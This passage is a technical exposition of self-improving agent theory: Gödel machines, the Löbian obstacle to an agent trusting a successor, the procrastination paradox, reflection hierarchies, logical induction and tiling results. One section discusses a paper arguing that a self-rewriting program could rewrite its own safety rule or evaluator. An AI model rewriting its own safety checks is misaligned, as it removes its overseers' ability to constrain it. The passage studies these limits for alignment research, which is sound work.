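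Critics often cite Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Being an improvement looks like such a property. Schmidhuber replies that the machine ignores the undecidable cases and uses the improvements it can prove. He adds that Rice's theorem concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a machine with a limited life encounters only a limited number of events.

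Rice's theorem does not show that Gödel machines are impossible. It rules out a procedure that gives the right answer for every program, but the machine needs only some proofs, and these can be very short. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the initial solver begins with a long set-up phase that brings no reward, while the environment rewards every press of a lever. It is easy to prove that the machine should stop the set-up and start pressing the lever.

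But a limited lifetime doesn't make the general problem easy. A machine with 1,000,000 steps left can't settle the comparison by simulating both futures, because the simulation would take at least as many steps as the machine has left. It needs a proof much shorter than the events the proof describes, and nothing guarantees that one exists.

Schmidhuber also argues that these limits shouldn't worry us, because if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. This seems too strong, since engineers regularly adopt changes they have only tested. His own earlier "success-story algorithm" kept self-modifications that were followed by faster reward and undid the rest. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent system built on language models, also relies on tests despite its name. A true Gödel machine would reject any change supported only by test results, unless its axioms allowed it to turn those results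 into a proof about expected utility.

### Attempts to build one

Practical work began at IDSIA, the Swiss institute where the design originated, with the paper *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011). A second paper on implementation followed in 2012. Steunebrink described the project in an interview with Muehlhauser, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013). His version of the machine adds a scheduler that divides time between the solver and the searcher, and the searcher can also rewrite the scheduler.

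The main product was Sleight, a programming system for code that inspects and changes itself while it runs. Programs run on a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and can read and alter its internal records, including their own source code and the list of procedures in progress. The virtual machine works in tiny blocks and can be interrupted between any two of them, which gave a program on an ordinary desktop computer about 50 million chances per second to examine itself. A program could easily cripple itself, but according to Steunebrink it could not crash the virtual machine.

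Steunebrink considered the technical problem of self-inspection solved, but work on the proofs remained. He was still encoding the rules by which Sleight executes programs in a form that a program running on Sleight could reason about, and he named Löb's theorem as a possible theoretical obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would work, because they normally assume that the data stay fixed during the reasoning, and in a Gödel machine the data include the running prover. Schmidhuber had solved part of this problem on paper by designing the instruction that records memory contents so that it does not read anything that might change during the reading.

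In the 2013 interview, Steunebrink called the implementation "ongoing work" and mentioned no rewrite that the machine had proved useful. He wasn't very optimistic about programming an "ultimate algorithm" and waiting for it to improve itself, and was working on a separate project to build systems that grow under human supervision. His implementation was therefore a platform on which someone might build a Gödel machine, with the axioms still incomplete and the search for useful proofs untested.

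### A claim about introspective programs

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, July 2026) attempts to extend the optimality theorem to a different design. The paper starts from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which implies that a program can work from a complete copy of its own source code. It uses this theorem to construct a program that simulates itself for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version of itself, which then does the same.

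This loop has no optimality guarantee, because the evaluator could be anything. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues therefore replace the evaluator with a checker that accepts only proofs of Schmidhuber's target theorem, and the modifier with BIOPS. After adding a set of axioms and a utility function, they prove that the resulting program is equivalent to a Gödel machine and conclude that its rewrites are globally optimal. The equivalence is unsurprising, since the new parts are the Gödel machine's own acceptance test and proof searcher. "Globally optimal" again means only that switching is better than waiting. They assume only that the axioms are consistent and write that this makes the proof "a true utility comparison". That is false in the cases described above, where a consistent theory proves a false target theorem.

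The equivalence also appears to leave out speed. Zhang and colleagues treat two systems as equivalent if they start with the same code, go through the same rewrites, and behave the same towards the environment in between, however many steps each one takes. A program that simulates its own code will probably run much more slowly than the machine it imitates, and Schmidhuber's utility function depends on elapsed time. In the worked example, installing the 9-step solver increases the total reward only if more than 10,000 steps remain. If each simulated step takes 200 real ones, a machine with 1,000,000 real steps left completes 5,000 simulated steps. It gets 444 rewards if it switches and 500 if it keeps its current solver. Acting on a proof that was correct for the original machine would therefore leave the slower one worse off, unless the axioms also described the simulation.

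In the main text, Zhang and colleagues write that an introspective self-improver "inevitably forfeits global optimality" and only approaches it as the simulated period grows. This is more cautious than the appendix. The two statements may be compatible if the warning applies to programs that evaluate rewrites by simulation, while the theorem applies to programs that require a proof. In that case, the theorem doesn't cover how existing self-improving systems evaluate rewrites.

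Zhang and colleagues also conclude, in an argument that applies to Gödel machines, that no part of the source code is structurally immune to rewriting. A safety rule written there holds only as long as the evaluator protects it, and the evaluator can itself be rewritten. They infer that a rule that must always hold has to be enforced from outside the program. However, their proof uses an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that steps through all possible programs. It shows that the architecture permits rewriting a safety rule or the evaluator, which is a good reason to keep critical controls outside the program, but it doesn't show that a machine with a working proof checker would ever do so.

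None of these results requires the program to contain a language model. Zhang and colleagues describe current models as only "quasi-introspective", partly because a model cannot read all of its own weights while it runs. So even if the optimality theorem carried over completely, it would not yet apply to any language model they reviewed.

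## Why an agent cannot vouch for a successor that reasons as it does

The designer of an agent with a proof checker trusts the agent because the checker accepts only valid proofs and the theorems of the agent's theory T are true. Before building a successor of the same design, the agent can read the successor's code and prove that its checker works. But if the successor also uses T, the agent cannot prove that T's theorems are true, unless T is inconsistent and so proves everything.

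*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) introduced this problem. The goal was to design agents that "tile", meaning that they approve successors with the same decision rule and goals, which then do the same, like tiles repeating across a floor. The Löbian obstacle is that a proof-based agent cannot prove that a successor using the same theory proves only truths.

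### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Let T ⊢ φ mean that T proves the sentence φ. T can express this claim in its own language as the sentence □φ. If ⊥ is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then ¬□⊥ states that T is consistent.

In this notation, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if T is consistent and contains elementary arithmetic, then T does not prove ¬□⊥. Löb's theorem extends this to every sentence φ:

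If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when T can already prove φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is ⊥, because □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □. If T proves a sentence, it also proves that it does so, because checking a proof is a finite calculation. T can prove this first fact about itself, so T ⊢ □ψ → □□ψ. And T knows that proofs can be joined, so T ⊢ □(ψ → χ) → (□ψ → □χ). Gödel's method of self-reference then supplies a sentence L for which T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → φ). The argument runs as follows:

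1. T proves L → (□L → φ), so by joining proofs it also proves □L → (□□L → □φ).
2. T proves □L → □□L. With step 1, this gives □L → □φ.
3. Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □L → φ.
4. The sentence □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore also □L.
5. Steps 3 and 4 together give φ.

### The argument the agent would like to make

Suppose the pump's agent can replace its proposer with a faster one overnight. The checker, the theory and the fallback stay the same, and utility depends only on tomorrow's water level. Tomorrow the gauge will read "low" with probability 0.60 and "high" with probability 0.39. With probability 0.01 the computer fails and the tank ends the day empty. The fallback fills the tank halfway after either reading, so an agent that always used it would have an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.50 = 0.495.

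Fallenstein and Soares write the expected utility of a rewrite *a* as

EU(*o*, *a*) = P′(∗) · EU′∗ + Σ P′(*o*′) · EU′(*o*′, π′(*o*′)).

Here P′(∗) is the probability of a breakdown and EU′∗ is the utility if one occurs. The sum runs over the successor's possible observations *o*′, π′ is its policy, and EU′ scores its actions. The agent can then try to prove that the rewrite is at least as good as the fallback:

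1. The expected utility of the rewrite is 0.01 × 0, plus 0.60 times the score of the successor's action after "low", plus 0.39 times the score of its action after "high".
2. If the successor used its fallback after both readings, the total would be 0.495, which equals the value of the current agent's fallback.
3. The successor's code shows that it always takes either its fallback or an action with a valid proof in T that the action scores at least 0.50.
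4. Whatever T proves about these scores is true.
5. The successor's action therefore scores at least 0.50 after either reading, and the rewrite is worth at least 0.495.

The designer used the same reasoning to trust the original agent. Step 4 was an assumption the designer made from outside T, but the agent has to prove it inside T. Fallenstein and Soares therefore add what we can call the trust axiom, a rule that supplies the following for every property φ(*n*) of numbers:

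T ⊢ ∀*n* (□φ(*n*) → φ(*n*)).

Because there are finitely many actions and observations, the agent can number them and apply the axiom to the inequalities it needs, and the proof then succeeds.

### Adding the trust axiom

A theory can include the trust axiom about itself, but the axiom then lets the theory prove its own consistency, by taking φ to be 0 = 1. By Gödel's second theorem, the theory is therefore inconsistent.

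In the pump example, Dud, a program that scores 0.30, previously needed a forged proof that 0.30 ≥ 0.50, which the checker rejected. The trust axiom now supplies "if T proves that Dud scores at least as well as the fallback, then it does". Löb's theorem turns this into a proof that Dud scores at least as well as the fallback. Every line of this proof follows the rules, so even a perfect checker accepts it.

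Adopting the axiom only for the inequalities that the agent needs doesn't limit the damage, because Löb's theorem applies to each sentence separately. With the restricted axiom, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. Fallenstein and Soares point out that this makes the new fallback the worst of all possible policies.

### The procrastination paradox

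The same failure appears in an example with very little logic. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its code stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step. Pressing has utility 1, and waiting has whatever utility the agent's next choice achieves. The fallback is to press.

The agent may wait if it can prove that waiting has a utility of at least 1. It argues as follows:

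1. Suppose I wait. At the next step I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it, the utility is 1.
3. If I wait again, I will have found a proof that waiting then has a utility of at least 1.
4. My proofs are correct, so in that case the utility really is at least 1.
5. Either way the button gets pressed, so I may wait now.

The agent waits. At every later step it is in the same situation, finds the same proof that the button will be pressed, and waits again, so it never presses the button.

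Step 4 is the trust axiom. Each decision to wait depends on a later proof, which depends on a still later one, and nothing ever makes any of them true. A deadline would change the informal argument. If the agent had to press the button within ten steps, it could not rely on a later choice at the tenth step and would have to press. Waiting at the first nine steps would then have been harmless. (The formal theory with the trust axiom would still be inconsistent, so a deadline would not repair it.)

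Fallenstein and Soares use the paradox to argue that the problem extends beyond the technicalities of formal proofs. The informal argument requires only that the agent trust its later reasoning enough, and researchers have found versions of it in two attempts to avoid the Löbian obstacle. The argument seems right as a warning about any system that treats its future conclusions as evidence for themselves, but it doesn't show that every useful form of trust causes this problem.

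### Leaving the trust axiom out

If the agent and its successor both use ZFC without the trust axiom, the agent no longer accepts Dud, because ZFC is consistent as far as anyone knows. But the agent also can no longer justify step 4 of its argument for the faster proposer. It can prove that the successor acts only on valid proofs, but not that the proofs' conclusions about those actions are true. For the same reason, it cannot approve a rewrite that only renames a variable in the proposer's code.

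The gap is unavoidable for any argument that covers every proposer. Suppose T could prove that a successor using T does at least as well as its fallback, whatever its proposer. If a proof in T favoured Dud, some proposer would submit that proof and the successor would load Dud. T could therefore prove that if it has a proof favouring Dud, then Dud is at least as good as the fallback. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that Dud is at least as good as the fallback, although arithmetic shows that it is worse. So a consistent agent cannot prove, for a successor with the same theory, the general guarantee that the designer proved for the original agent.

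A proof about one particular proposer may still be possible. With only two gauge readings, the agent could run the new proposer on both, check the proofs it returns and repeat them itself, without having to trust T in general. However, this requires the agent to do all of the successor's thinking in advance. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain that this is usually impossible because a successor whose actions the agent could work out in every situation would not be any smarter than the agent. They follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in calling this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge. An agent must therefore judge a smarter successor by general properties of its design, and the obstacle arises when it tries to do so.

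The loss of step 4 has one advantage, because it stops the agent from waiting forever. In the button example, the ZFC-based agent cannot use its future proofs to show that waiting is acceptable, so it takes its fallback action and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as "the way that ZFC solves the procrastination paradox". Waiting and the harmless rewrite both depend on trusting later proofs, so the agent refuses both. Any solution therefore has to allow the rewrite without also allowing the agent to wait forever.

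The ZFC-based agent presses the button only because pressing is the fallback. If waiting were the fallback, the checker would allow the agent to press, since no action can have a utility above 1. But if the proposer returned an error at every step, the agent would never press the button.

### The objection to Gödel machines

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. They describe a Gödel machine as an agent that has a proposer and a checker, and whose fallback is to remain such an agent. The machine therefore relies on its own future proofs whether it accepts a rewrite or continues unchanged.

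The simplest case is a rewrite into another Gödel machine with the same theory. For example, the machine with 1,000,000 steps left could replace its 10-step solver with a 9-step solver and keep its proof searcher. In one version of this example, the searcher would later find a 5-step solver, so switching now is slightly better than waiting. To prove this by a general argument, the machine has to show that the rewrites its successor accepts will be improvements. But it can't even prove that the theory used to justify those rewrites is consistent.

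The obstacle also affects the comparison between switching and continuing unchanged. Suppose the proposed rewrite installs the 9-step solver, deletes the searcher and earns 111,000 rewards. If the machine's theory is inconsistent and the machine waits, it might soon find a proof that exploits the contradiction and happens to install the 5-step solver, earning almost 199,800 rewards. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that switching is better. Oddly, the possibility of faulty reasoning counts in favour of waiting, because the target theorem requires the machine to beat whatever waiting would in fact produce.

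Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the machine cannot prove that any action is strictly better than its fallback. This conclusion appears too strong. In one of the earlier examples, the axioms limited how fast any solver could be and how quickly the machine could make any rewrite. These limits apply even to a rewrite that the machine accepts by mistake, so waiting cannot do better than switching now, and the machine can prove this without trusting its future proofs. Their objection still applies when the axioms allow a much better rewrite, which is probably the usual case for a machine meant to keep improving.

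Schmidhuber's 2003 paper came a decade before this objection, but its general reply to incompleteness partly applies. The machine ignores any rewrite it cannot prove useful, so the obstacle does not make it accept bad rewrites. But the machine may also ignore a class of good ones, including most rewrites that would leave it able to improve further.

### Limited resources and probabilities

Real machines have limited memory and time, whereas Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. These limits don't remove the problem, because a version of the theorem also holds for reasoners with bounded resources (Critch, 2016, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*).

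Using probabilities is a more promising approach, because an agent that maximizes expected utility doesn't need certainty that its successor's theory is sound. Suppose the pump's agent is 99.9 per cent confident in T, and expects the faster proposer to raise the average score from 0.50 to 0.55 if T is sound. Even if the tank always ended the day empty when T was unsound, the rewrite would be worth about 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.55 = 0.544, well above 0.495, so the agent would accept it. But a successor of the same kind also acts on probabilities, so the agent has to decide how far to trust those probabilities as well as the proofs in T.

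Researchers have disagreed about how much this helps. In 2013, Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues described a way of assigning probabilities to logical sentences, including sentences about the probabilities themselves. A comment on the blog post *Probabilistic Löb theorem* notes that any such assignment must violate a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem, which therefore cannot hold in general. But *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post presenting the 2013 result, cautions that the result does not resolve the Löbian obstacle, which would also require a computable way of assigning the probabilities and a worked example of a self-modifying agent using it.

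Fallenstein later found that this system suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems do. Soares and Fallenstein therefore say that many of the Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics. In *Understanding Trust*, however, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. They add that Armstrong did not prove that such agents tile, and they sketch proofs that some do.

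These positions can be reconciled. Even if Löb's theorem fails for probabilities, an agent may still postpone a task forever because it is confident in its later choices. Avoiding the theorem removes one reason why trust is impossible, but it doesn't show that a particular agent's trust is justified.

### Keeping the checker fixed

A designer could also forbid the agent from changing its checker or its theory. The agent could still replace its proposer and its pump programs, but every change would have to pass the original checker. The designer would vouch for that checker from outside, as with a single decision, and the agent would never have to approve a new one.

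This restriction is sensible but not enough. The agent in the button example never changes its code, yet it still fails because it relies on its own future proofs. A fixed checker avoids the problem if the target theorem also evaluates each action on the assumption that the agent will use only its fallback from then on. The agent then has no reason to prove anything about its later decisions. The designer, who believes that T is sound, can still conclude that each accepted action leaves the agent at least as well off as using the fallback throughout. However, the agent can't choose an action whose main benefit is better decisions later, such as installing a faster proposer.

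Engineers regularly prove facts about complicated programs, despite the theorems about what is unprovable, because those facts rarely depend on whether the program's own conclusions are true. Suppose a short routine switches off a pump whenever the tank's gauge reads 90 per cent. The agent controlling the pump can prove that its successor keeps this routine and sends every command through it. It can also prove that the successor's checker rejects invalid proofs. Löb's theorem does not block either proof. If the gauge and the switch work as the axioms describe, the agent can show that its successor will not overfill the tank, even though it cannot show in general that the successor's decisions will be good.

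## Ways to prove that a successor can be trusted

The Löbian obstacle arises when an agent and its successor use the same theory, so the simplest way to avoid it is to give the successor a weaker theory. Researchers have also tried having the agent trust its successor only on certain kinds of statements, and replacing proofs with probabilities.

### Theories that run out

Fallenstein and Soares describe a construction that goes back to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff. Let T0 be ZFC. T1 is T0 plus axioms stating that whatever T0 proves is true, and each later theory extends the one before it in the same way. An agent using T7 can then complete the argument for the pump's faster proposer, provided that the successor uses T6. The agent could not previously justify the step that the successor's theory proves only truths about the scores, but T7 has this as an axiom. The T6 agent can approve a T5 successor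 in the same way. After seven rewrites the agent uses ZFC, and the argument no longer works.

All these theories are consistent if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an infinite number so large that ZFC cannot prove it exists. The construction also avoids the procrastination paradox. An agent that starts with T7 can put off pressing the button at most seven times, because at T0 it can no longer justify waiting.

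A designer could start with a billion theories instead of seven, but they might not last long. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving the code unchanged as a rewrite into an identical agent. An agent that used up one theory per decision and made a thousand decisions a second would run out in less than twelve days, and could then no longer approve successors. The loss of mathematical strength along the way seems less serious, since ZFC is enough for almost any proof about pumps.

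Two theories cannot prove each other's consistency either. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, point out that if T and U each proved the other's consistency, T could combine the two proofs into a proof of its own consistency. The same holds for longer loops, in which each theory proves the consistency of the next.

### A sequence that never runs out

Trust could also pass along an infinite sequence, in which T0 trusts T1, T1 trusts T2, and so on without end. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* illustrates the danger with a parable in which a mathematician justifies a theorem by citing her advisor's proof, which cites the proof of the advisor's advisor, and so on forever, so nobody has actually proved the theorem.

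Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of consistent theories in which each theory proves that everything the next one proves is true. But these theories are unsound, as the theories in any such sequence must be. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that every theory in such a sequence has only nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones. Such a theory could prove that the button gets pressed at some time even though it never does, because that time is one of the extra numbers and not 0, 1, 2 and so on.

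In December 2013, Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, described a sequence that avoids this problem by asking for less trust. It came out of joint work with Christiano. Each theory is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for whole numbers, plus one more axiom:

Tₙ = PA + "if *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

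Here every proof has a code number. An agent using T5 can check by calculation that 5 does not encode such a proof, and then derive that T6 is consistent. An agent using T6 does the same with 6 to derive that T7 is consistent, and because the numbers keep going up, the agent never reaches a last theory.

Consistency is normally much weaker than truth, but it is enough for statements of the form "for every time *t*, this checkable condition holds". Suppose T6 proves that the workshop is dry at every time, but it floods at time 1,000. If the model of the world is computable, simulating it up to time 1,000 is a finite calculation, so T6 also proves that the workshop floods at time 1,000. T6 would then be inconsistent. But T5 proves that T6 is consistent, so an agent using T5 can conclude that the workshop stays dry.

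This argument fails for "the button eventually gets pressed". If T6 proves this and nobody ever presses the button, no finite calculation can reveal the error, because simulating any number of steps shows only that nobody has pressed it yet. T6 could therefore be consistent and wrong, so T5 cannot rely on it. In this sequence, an agent can pass on a guarantee that a disaster never happens, but not a guarantee that it will eventually achieve something. It can also pass on a guarantee with a deadline, such as "the button gets pressed by day 10", because a finite calculation can check it.

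Every theory in the sequence is consistent if ZFC is. Working inside ZFC, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that encodes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing, so Tₙ is equivalent to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus the statement that PA is consistent, and *n* such additions give T0. ZFC proves all these theories consistent, so it proves that if T0 is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T0 were in fact inconsistent, ZFC could verify this by calculation and would therefore prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZFC would then be inconsistent. The same follows for the later theories, because an inconsistency in one would make the one before it inconsistent too. Since each Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, every added axiom is true, so the theories are also sound.

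However, each agent can verify only the next link. PA can check each number separately, but it cannot show that every Tₙ proves that its successor can be trusted, because PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. Łełyk and Walsh say this limit is general, and they credit Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay with an earlier theorem that computable sequences of this kind exist but that PA never proves the whole chain for any of them.

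Each theory in Fallenstein's sequence is slightly weaker than the one before, because the earlier theory can prove the later one consistent and the later one cannot prove this itself. But the total loss is limited. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same strength by this measure.

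### How much trust an infinite sequence can carry

Infinite sequences of theories can carry forward some guarantees of achievement as well as safety, although Fallenstein's result might suggest otherwise. Łełyk and Walsh's survey of such sequences describes a computable one in which each theory proves the next "1-consistent", which means that the next theory proves no false statement of the form "at some time, this checkable condition holds". This is impossible one level higher, since Pakhomov and Walsh had proved that no program can list an infinite sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each proves that the next is 2-consistent.

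| Form of statement | Example | Does a computable infinite sequence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| At every time, a condition holds | The workshop never floods | Yes, including Fallenstein's |
| At some time, a condition holds | Someone eventually presses the button | Yes, but not Fallenstein's |
| After every time, a condition holds at some later time | The tank keeps getting refilled | Yes, but not Fallenstein's |
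| From some time on, a condition always holds | After some day, the tank never runs dry again | No |

The last row covers theories that are right about all statements of that form and trust their successors about them. Łełyk and Walsh find sequences of such theories, but these are too complicated for any program to list, so an agent could not use them. Their theorems also cover only theories, so an agent built on the 1-consistent sequence would still have to find each proof within its time limit.

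Fallenstein and Soares use the 2013 sequence to carry forward a guarantee about total utility. They give later time steps less weight, so that the weights have a finite sum, and restate the target theorem as a claim about every pair of times T and T′. The utility the rewrite has earned by T, plus the most it could still earn, must be at least the utility the fallback has earned by T′. If the utilities and weights are computable, this condition can be checked for each pair.

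Suppose the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2, and the pump's fallback earns 0.5 a day before weighting. If a rewrite leaves the tank empty for two days, it can earn at most 0.5 from then on, while the fallback has already earned 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the failure shows up after two days. An agent with this target theorem can therefore pass on an improvement guarantee through any number of rewrites, but only if its utility function gives distant achievements very little weight.

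### Asking for something other than truth

*Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements trust using a real theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language that can describe properties and functions as well as objects. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a very large infinite number exists and use it to build a model of HOL inside HOL. Whatever HOL proves is true in this model, and they ensure that a statement means the same inside the model as outside, so if HOL proves a statement, the statement is true.

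They then assume an endless hierarchy of such numbers to obtain "model polymorphism", a method for verifying systems that replace themselves. The proofs leave the level as a variable instead of naming T7 or T6, so the successor can use the same code as its predecessor. The method requires a strong assumption about infinity, and an agent still seems to use up a level each time it trusts a successor, even though the code contains no decreasing counter.

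Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, adds to PA a predicate meaning that a statement is "assertible", or rationally justified. The resulting system can affirm that its own theorems are assertible without running into Löb's theorem, because it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. But an agent whose goal is a full water tank wants "the tank will be full" to be true. To act when it knows only that this statement is assertible, the agent needs a decision rule that treats assertibility as good enough, and the designer has to justify that rule from outside the system.

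In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) has the agent prove that safety proofs will exist later, which also avoids proving directly that the successor is safe. The Löbian obstacle doesn't block such a proof, and a designer who believes the theory is sound can conclude that the later safety proofs are right. Payor expects the method to be brittle, and any version of it would have to rule out the button example.

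*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief have a similar problem if the agent can form self-referential sentences. The proof of Löb's theorem still works when □ means "the agent knows", provided that whenever the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it. Game theorists and computer scientists often add an axiom that whatever a rational agent knows is true. It then follows that the agent knows every statement, including false ones. The standard logic of belief, which assumes only that beliefs do not contradict each other, proves with self-referential sentences that the agent believes a contradiction.

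Ahrenbach proposes two replacement logics with weaker axioms. He considers dropping the axiom that knowledge is true, but says this would need a strong philosophical defence. Weaker axioms may well describe human reasoners better, but they probably offer little help to an agent with a proof checker. The designer of a logic of belief can decide whether an agent always knows what it believes, but the corresponding principle holds automatically in a formal theory.

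### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Let P(φ) be the probability that the system of Christiano and colleagues (2013) assigns to a sentence φ, which may itself mention P. The system's reflection principle states that for any two fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P("*a* < P(φ) < *b*") = 1.

The system is certain of its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not exactly. The sentence G, defined as "P(G) < 0.5", shows why. If P(G) were above 0.5, the system would be certain of this, so it would be certain that G was false and P(G) would be 0. If P(G) were below 0.5, the system would be certain that G was true and P(G) would be 1. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that P(G) lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but it can't be certain that P(G) is exactly 0.5, because then it would be certain that G was false and P(G) would be 0.

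*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* uses a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable P exists, but no computer can calculate it. The system is also still subject to the procrastination paradox, partly because the ordinary rules of probability allow P to assign probability 1 to "the button gets pressed at some time" and probability 0 to "the button gets pressed at time *t*" for every ordinary number *t*. An agent with these probabilities can be certain that the button will get pressed while expecting never to press it.

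### A market in logical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace this idealized P with a computable procedure that revises its probabilities as it calculates. The construction works like a market:

1. Each day, a theorem prover may publish newly proved statements.
2. Traders buy and sell shares in statements. A share pays 1 if its statement turns out to be true, and its price is the current probability.
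3. Every trader is a program that runs reasonably fast. The procedure lists all such programs, limits how much each can lose, and adds their orders together.
4. It then sets the day's prices so that the combined orders can make almost no profit.

As a result, no fast trader can make unlimited profits against this procedure, called a logical inductor, while risking only a limited amount. Demski and colleagues explain how this relaxes a traditional test of rationality, which says that nobody should be able to offer you a set of bets you are sure to lose. That test assumes a bookmaker who knows all the logical consequences of your beliefs, while a logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers with limited computing power.

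An inductor comes to trust its future prices because a trader could profit if it did not. Suppose new pump programs keep appearing forever, and a share in "this program fills the tank to at least 80 per cent" always costs 0.40 when the program appears and 0.60 a month later. A trader who buys at once and sells a month later gains 0.20 per share every time. No inductor can let this continue forever, so today's price has to approach today's estimate of the later price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a self-trust property of this kind. Roughly, the inductor's present probability for a statement, given that the statement's later price will be above 0.60, is at least about 0.60.

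The property holds only in the long run, and the inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything. It may even assign a sentence a probability of 100 per cent and lower it later, as long as it doesn't do this in a pattern that a fast trader can exploit forever. Trusting future probabilities also doesn't settle whether a successor will act well on them. Demski and colleagues found that logical induction does not yet support the decision theory they wanted to use. One difficulty is that, on any day, a sentence listing all of the inductor's current probabilities is much longer than any sentence it has evaluated, so it has not evaluated a complete description of its own beliefs.

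### Agents that gain nothing by changing themselves

Demski and colleagues address decisions directly, using updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in. In one example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45. After heads, an ordinary agent has no reason to pay, so before the toss it would have wanted to rewrite itself so that it would pay. A UDT agent pays without needing to rewrite itself.

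The first tiling proof covers an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that the environment rewards only outward behaviour, so a robot that rewires itself does no better than one that only acts as if it had. But such an agent works out every future decision in advance, which violates the Vingean principle. The main theorem covers an agent that chooses one action at a time and doesn't know its later choices.

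Suppose the pump's agent could rewire itself tonight so that a low reading tomorrow always leads it to load Careful, worth 0.75. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

1. Rewiring is worth exactly as much as pretending to rewire and then loading Careful anyway ("Fine-Grained Fairness").
2. This can't be worth more than the best possible combination of an action tonight and an action tomorrow.
3. The agent expects at least that much from "tomorrow I will do my part of the best combination, whatever it is" ("Faith in Joint Argmax").
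4. It is certain that tomorrow's best action, judged separately, is also part of the best combination ("Action Coordination").
5. It is certain that it will choose tomorrow's action by this rule ("Knowledge of Decision Procedure"). Leaving tomorrow's choice open is therefore worth at least as much as rewiring.

A further assumption, "Limited Self-Modification", is that each rewrite changes the response to just one other observation and cannot force another rewrite. Under these assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, but it may be indifferent and might then do so anyway. The agent also has no incentive to correct its own mistakes. If its model leaves out the pressure in the inlet pipe, for example, it sees no reason to change the rule by which it chose Surge.

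Step 4 rules out a real problem. In another example, an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, without remembering its first choice. It receives $10 for choosing green twice, $5 for choosing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, red is the better choice now, so it may end up with only $5, and it would then have a reason to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues describe their proofs as sketches and consider step 3 a serious weakness. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The theorem also needs an agent that can form expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and colleagues' system could provide this, but it isn't computable.

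### Agents that estimate their own choices imperfectly

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a later manuscript that appears not to be peer-reviewed, weakens step 3 by allowing the agent to undervalue its future choice by up to some amount ε. It shows that rewiring can then look better than the best alternative by at most ε.

Suppose the pump's agent expects to misjudge tomorrow's options one time in ten and load Early, worth 0.55, instead of Careful, worth 0.75. Leaving the choice open is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.73, so rewiring appears to gain 0.02. This error doesn't grow through the remaining steps if those steps hold exactly. If the agent can also be wrong about them, the errors add up.

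The manuscript then considers an agent that keeps learning how much its actions are worth. Under certain conditions, the apparent advantage of self-modification, averaged over all rounds so far, shrinks to zero. One condition is that the agent's choice after one observation reveals nothing about its choice after another. According to the manuscript, the designer can drop this condition either by accepting an agent that may not find the best policy overall or by requiring the agent to keep exploring its environment.

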